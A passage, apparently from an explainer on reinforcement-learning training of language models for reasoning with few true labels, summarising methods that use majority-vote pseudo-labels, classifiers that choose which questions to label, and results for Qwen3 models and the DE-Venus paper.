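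Nobody can calculate this difference before getting the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the spread of answers and the length of responses. Questions keep their majority label if one classifier predicts it is probably right. Another classifier selects which of the remaining questions get a true label, and training skips the rest. With the same 20% budget, Qwen3-8B reached 43.6%, a point below full labelling. Qwen3-4B reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for majority labels alone and 41.1% for full labelling. The best setting for Qwen3-4B kept majority labels on a quarter of the questions, so training skipped more than half of them.

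Fewer labels may sometimes be enough. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports configurations that use 10% of the labels and beat full labelling on standard reasoning tests. Some methods in the paper's software use trusted examples to decide which model-generated labels to accept. A true label can then also improve training on other questions, as long as the model's mistakes on the labelled questions resemble its mistakes elsewhere.
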